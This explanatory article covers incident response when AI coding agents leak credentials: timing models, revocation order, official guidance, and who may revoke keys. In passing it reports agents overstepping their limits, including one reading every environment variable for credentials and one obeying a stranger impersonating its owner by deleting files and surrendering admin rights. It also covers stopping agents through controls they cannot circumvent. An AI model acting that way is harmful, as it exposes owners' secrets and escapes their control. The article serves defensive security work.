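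The company now also checks all pull requests, which are proposals to add commits to a project's main version, for credentials. In a public repository, those commits are usually public before the check runs, so the check can keep a key out of the main version but can't prevent the leak. A check on the developer's machine or during the push would run early enough to prevent it. GitHub's default block should already have covered Together AI's public repository, and Faisal doesn't explain why the commit got through. GitHub may not have recognised the credential, or somebody may have overridden the block or switched it off.

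Together AI has also changed its rules for using coding agents and no longer stores new accounts' prompts by default. An outsider with a stolen credential can't download prompts that were never stored. Existing customers have to turn storage off themselves.

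## How much time is left when an agent causes the leak

Suppose a coding agent pushes a working AWS key to a public GitHub repository at 14:00. Let T be the time to first use, and let D, A and R be the times the owner needs to detect the leak, decide what to do and make the revocation take effect. The leak is harmless only if

D + A + R < T.

The owner can shorten the three times on the left but cannot affect T, and learns T only afterwards, if the issuer's logs show it.

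### Three responses against three first attempts

The three response times are assumptions. In the automatic response, a scanner finds the key in 30 seconds and a prewritten rule immediately triggers revocation, which takes another 30 seconds, for a total of one minute. In the second, an alert reaches a person on call after one minute. That person takes 24 minutes to get to a computer and decide, then five to revoke the key, for a total of 30 minutes. In the third, somebody opens an email alert at 9:00 the next morning and deals with it by 10:00, 20 hours after the leak.

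The values of T come from decoy experiments. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that somebody used Cybenari's GitHub decoy after 127 seconds. The first outsider tried one of Codatus's keys after six minutes, and the key Pack hid in an online shop went untested for three days.

| Response (assumed) | T = 127 seconds | T = 6 minutes | T = 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 1 minute | 67 seconds to spare | 5 minutes to spare | Almost 3 days to spare |
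| Person on call, 30 minutes | 28 minutes late | 24 minutes late | 71.5 hours to spare |
| Email read the next day, 20 hours | Almost 20 hours late | Almost 20 hours late | 52 hours to spare |

Only the automatic response is fast enough for the two GitHub decoys, and even that might have been too late for Comparitech's key, which somebody used within a minute. The person on call would be too late for both GitHub decoys even if they took 15 minutes instead of 30.

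A late response can still prevent most of the damage. With T at six minutes, an outsider has the key for 24 minutes if a person on call responds, and for almost 20 hours if the owner waits for the email. Most of the outsiders in Codatus's experiment only tested the keys, so an owner who revoked a key after half an hour would often do so before anybody did real harm. Half an hour would be too late against the EleKtra-Leak attacker, whose program made more than 400 calls in seven minutes.

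T also varies from leak to leak, so a more realistic measure is how often a response comes before the first attempt. Cabra gives an average of 17 minutes for Entro's keys. If the times followed an exponential distribution with that average, a one-minute response would come first in 94% of cases (e^(−1/17)) and a 30-minute response in 17% (e^(−30/17)). The real odds for the one-minute response may be better, because this distribution puts 41% of first attempts in the first nine minutes, when Entro saw none.

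### Whether one minute is realistic

An owner can't count on the issuer to respond automatically within a minute. AWS quarantined McCarthy's key 22 seconds after it appeared on GitLab, but it took between 4.5 and 9 hours to quarantine the keys in Codatus's GitHub repositories. Those repositories had been private before they became public, and GitHub may process them more slowly than new commits, though nobody has published a test of that explanation. An owner who wants a one-minute response needs their own scanner and a program to revoke keys.

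A human response can also take far longer than 30 minutes. In the case of the contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, detection took almost six months. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that nine automated warnings from GitGuardian went unanswered before a journalist contacted the agency. After that, deciding to revoke the AWS keys and revoking them took more than 48 hours. CISA had a plan for security incidents, but it didn't cover GitHub or cloud services, so staff had to write one early in the incident (HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*).

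An agent probably makes no difference to T in public code, because a scanner reads a commit the same way whoever wrote it. An agent can slow detection, however, because GitGuardian sends its automated warnings to the account that published the secret. If the agent commits under a service account, the warning may go to a mailbox that nobody reads. Detection can also be faster than with a person, because the software that runs the agent can scan every push and raise an alarm automatically.

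### Tokens that expire within the hour

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a slow response. Suppose the agent leaks a one-hour token at a random point in its lifetime. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60 minutes. The token will expire before an attempt made six minutes after the leak in 10% of cases (6/60), and before an attempt made after 127 seconds in about 3.5% (127/3,600). For a 15-minute token, the figures rise to 40% and 14%.

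A token therefore seldom expires before the fastest scanners find it, but its expiry ends access within the hour even if nobody notices the leak. On average the token works for another 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for a permanent key whose owner reads the email the next day. If someone on call revokes the token after half an hour, the average falls to 22.5 minutes, because half of the tokens expire before then.

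Leaks don't really happen at random points in a token's lifetime, though. If an agent gets a one-hour token when it starts a task and pushes its work 50 minutes later, the leaked token has ten minutes left, which is still long enough for an outsider who arrives six minutes after the leak. If the agent commits as soon as it has the token, outsiders have nearly the full hour.

### How often a team would have to respond

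GitGuardian reports a leak rate of 1.5% for all public commits and 3.2% for commits assisted by Claude Code. At those rates, a team that makes 1,000 public commits a month would have 15 leaking commits, or 32 if Claude Code assisted with all of them. The real numbers could be lower, because both rates probably count secrets rather than commits, and Claude Code's rate had fallen by the end of 2025.

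Even 15 leaks a month would mean one every two days. If each took half an hour to handle, a person on call would spend 7.5 hours a month on 15 leaks and 16 hours on 32, partly at night if agents work around the clock. If all 32 were working AWS keys, then under the exponential assumption an outsider would try about 27 of them before the person on call revoked them, and about two before the automatic response did. These are upper estimates, because many leaked secrets are of other kinds or no longer work.

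### The order of response

The owner should revoke the leaked key first, because outsiders may try to use it within minutes and most of the other steps take longer. Unit 42 recommends revoking a key immediately even if it has only potentially leaked. On AWS, the owner can undo this step if something important breaks. This fits the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's advice that containment should be reversible and should stop ongoing harm first.

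Many people hide the file or the repository instead of rotating the key. The CISA contractor's GitHub account went offline soon after the agency heard about the leak, but the AWS keys kept working. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* describes how researchers later rebuilt the repository from GitHub's public records. In more than half of the cases those researchers had tracked earlier, developers who removed an exposed file never rotated the key.

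The next step is to stop the agent, preferably within the same minute. Once the key is revoked, the agent's next call with it fails, and an agent that is trying to finish its task may look for another credential, much as NordLayer's assistant read every environment variable when one file was missing (Udinmwen). An agent left running may also push the same key again, or push its replacement.

The owner should stop the agent from outside, by ending its process and cutting off its network access, rather than just asking it to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, argues that a stop must rest on controls the agent can't change or get around. It also describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. When the stranger told it to shut down, the agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

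*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments (sandboxes), issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones whenever a sandbox restarts. NVIDIA also says that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Quarantine wouldn't necessarily stop a leak on GitHub, because an agent that pushes to a repository it is allowed to use hasn't left its boundary.

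An agent may also have started sub-agents to do part of the work, and the legal scholar Kolt notes that stopping the agent may require action on each of them. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which cites Kolt, proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Revoking an ordinary key often leaves the keys created with it valid, so the owner has to look for any created with the leaked key and revoke them separately.

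The owner then turns to the other credentials that the agent could read. An agent that copied one key into a commit may have copied another into a log, a prompt or a different branch, and an outsider may already have found it. Revoking everything at once could stop many of the company's systems, so it makes sense to start with the credentials in files that the agent opened, according to its transcript. The owner can rotate the rest over the following days, starting with the most powerful. If the transcript is missing or incomplete, the owner has to assume that the agent read every credential it could reach.

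Once the keys no longer work, there is time to look for copies in the repository's history, logs, saved conversations and the agent's memory files. A revoked key in a memory file is useless to a thief, but the passwords next to it may not be, and the agent may try the old key again or repeat the method that led to the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with agents that contain a hidden malicious instruction, recommends rebuilding memories from records whose origin is known instead of simply restoring them, and this is sensible after an accidental leak too.

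The search should include images as well as text, and employees' personal accounts as well as the company's. Heaton (2026) notes in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that in most cases agents had put the leaked screenshots in personal accounts.

The issuer's access logs show whether anybody used the key. The owner should read them from the time of the leak, not the alert, and look for new users and keys as well as unfamiliar addresses. If the logs show that an intruder reached other systems, the owner has to go back to revoking credentials.

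The agent's transcript can show which files it opened, what it sent where, and whether a person approved the push. The transcript is hard to replace because a model usually doesn't produce exactly the same output again from the same input. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) therefore calls for keeping the prompts, the raw output and a record of every tool the agent used. The owner should switch off any automatic deletion when they stop the agent, and copy the sandbox before removing it. The transcript probably contains the leaked key and perhaps others, so only investigators should be able to read it.

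Repair comes last. The owner gives a new credential, with narrower permissions if possible, to the systems that need one. The owner also cleans up the repository and fixes whatever led the agent to publish the key. The agent should restart only after that, with its own credentials. The owner may have to restore an important service sooner, but can do that without restarting the agent.

### What the official guidance covers

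*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the main American guidance on security incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. It omits detailed instructions because the details change too often for a fixed document, so an owner who opens it after a leak will find only principles for preparing a plan.

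All seven of its examples of incidents involve an attacker, such as one who sends phishing emails or installs ransomware. But its definition also includes violations of an organisation's security policy. A key that an agent published by mistake can therefore count as an incident before anybody has misused it, and a team that waits for signs of an attacker would start responding too late.

The NIST document also places some steps too late for a leaked key. It mentions disabling breached accounts under eradication, which follows containment, and changing passwords under recovery. Revoking a leaked key is how responders contain the leak, so it can't wait for those stages. Nelson and colleagues do warn that leaving an intruder active to gather evidence can be dangerous, and that a superficial search for signs of compromise can let an incident continue elsewhere. Both warnings apply here, and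 the second is a good reason to search logs, memory files and personal accounts after revoking the key.

Guidance written for AI systems is more specific but not always consistent. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project under the standards body OASIS, has a summary that puts "rotate keys/tokens" under eradication and recovery, the fourth of five phases. Elsewhere, it lists revoking leaked keys as a containment measure. A team that followed only the summary might not revoke the key until it had finished isolating systems.

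The Coalition also calls for making forensic copies before containment. That is reasonable for an agent's memory, which a reset would erase, but poor advice for a leaked key. Revoking a key doesn't delete the issuer's record of who used it, so the owner loses little evidence by revoking it immediately.

Two research papers recommend revoking credentials first. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises isolating a suspect agent by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its task queue and copying its sandbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* starts by revoking the credentials of agents and automated programs because this works even if nobody yet knows what went wrong. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to disable a misused agent's tools and revoke the credentials of the connectors that link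 it to other services.

These lists mostly address agents that an attacker has taken over or tricked. Disabling such an agent's tools and revoking the credentials it uses removes most of the danger. But when an agent publishes a key by mistake, the key may belong to a different system, and an outsider can use it even if the agent is off. The NIST document and the Coalition's summary also set no time limit for revocation, although taking an hour instead of a minute leads to very different results on GitHub.

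CISA's response shows how key rotation can be delayed without a suitable plan. ASIS International reports that on the day the agency learned of the leak, it had the content removed from GitHub, kept a copy for analysis and revoked the contractor's access. It also took its whole development environment offline and reset credentials. These steps helped, but the leaked AWS keys still worked after the first day. CISA said rotation took longer than expected because its systems are complex and connected to those of partners, and it advises others to test their key management in advance.

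### Who may revoke without asking

A response can't take one minute if the responder has to ask a manager first. Nelson and colleagues recommend a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service. Revoking the wrong key can also shut down such a service, so the policy should explicitly cover revoking keys. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of responsibilities lists who decides to take a model offline and that the legal department is consulted, but it has no row for revoking a credential.

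An automatic rule is fastest, but it can cause an outage that a person would have avoided. Suppose that revoking a certain key has a 10% chance of causing a $10,000 outage, and that a person who looks first would prevent half of these outages. Looking first then saves $500 on average, but it leaves the key working for another 29 minutes. If a theft would cost $100,000, the wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of theft by less than half a percentage point. (All these figures are assumed.)

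For a key in public code, the added risk could easily be higher than that. An outsider explored the accounts behind two of Codatus's 75 keys, or 2.7%. However, some of those keys were public for up to 12 hours, and the outsider had nothing to steal. For a key in a repository that only colleagues can read, the added risk is probably much lower, so a person should look first.

With 32 leaks a month and a 10% chance that revoking a leaked credential causes an outage, a rule that revokes them automatically would cause about three outages a month, and somebody would soon switch it off. The best way to avoid this is to give each agent its own credentials, which no other system uses. Revoking them then stops only that agent, which the owner wants to stop anyway, so a rule can do it without human approval.

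Production systems also use some of the keys that an agent can read. The person on call should be able to revoke these keys without asking permission, except for those on a list that requires a second opinion. Nelson and colleagues note that choosing a response manually can be faster when criteria already exist. The list should be short because the most important keys are also the ones a thief can do the most with.

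Outside companies can have this authority too. NIST suggests organisations consider letting providers contain some incidents automatically, and GitGuardian says it can revoke a credential directly where the issuer supports it. The owner should specify in the contract which keys this authority covers.

The agent could react fastest, since it may know what it has just pushed. But an agent that can revoke any key could cause a large outage by mistake or because a stranger told it to. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that gave away its administrator rights when a stranger told it to. The agent may also fail to recognise its own mistake, so the owner needs another way to detect leaks. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent report leaks but revoke only its own credentials, so that anybody who tricks it can at worst stop it from working.

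Switching a key back on should be harder than switching it off. An agent that could reactivate its own key might do so simply because its task had failed. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a similar rule in a security system for companies that use AI agents. The system can cut off a person's or agent's access on suspicion, but in some cases only the security team can restore it, perhaps after interviewing the person and their manager.

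### When to assume compromise

Revoking a key ends access, but it doesn't show whether somebody has already used it. Assuming compromise means acting as if an outsider had read everything the key could open. The owner then replaces any credentials stored there and checks whether the law or a contract requires them to tell customers.

Outsiders have used decoy keys on GitHub and npm within a minute, so it is reasonable to assume that a working key in public code is compromised almost from the moment it leaks, unless complete logs show otherwise. Making the repository private doesn't change this, because outsiders kept using Codatus's keys after the repositories were private again. A few days without activity don't prove much either, since Pack notes that a crawler may collect a key long before anybody tests it.

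Good logs can justify a milder conclusion. CISA said its logs showed that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environment and that no customer or mission data was exposed. But the security consultant Philippe Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that he had tested the AWS keys and found they gave high-level access to three accounts. CISA may have left out this test because it did no harm, or may have meant something narrower by "used". An owner who makes a similar statement should account for every call made with the key, including researchers' calls.

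Even if no suspicious activity is visible, the owner should assume compromise if the service keeps no logs, if the logs don't go back to the leak, if they record sign-ins but not which data callers read, or if someone with the key could delete or change them. If an unexplained caller reached a store of other credentials, the owner should replace those credentials even if the logs don't show that the caller opened them.

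If a leaked key could only read public data or an empty test account, revoking it and checking the logs is enough. A team that investigated all 15 to 32 leaks a month as full intrusions would have little time for the serious ones.

Keys that an agent has only sent to a model provider are harder to judge. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, warns that anything a team pastes into an AI service may travel further than expected. Dragos's experiment showed outsiders using keys from prompts, but it did not show how likely this is for an ordinary prompt. The owner should still revoke such a key, and should assume somebody has used it if the provider reports a break-in or the issuer's logs show a call from a stranger.

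Decoy credentials can provide earlier evidence of a leak. GitGuardian recommends placing them next to real ones in the files that agents read. If somebody uses a decoy, the owner knows it has leaked and should assume that the real keys beside it have too. The real keys may have leaked even if nobody uses the decoy, because some scanners recognise decoys and avoid them.
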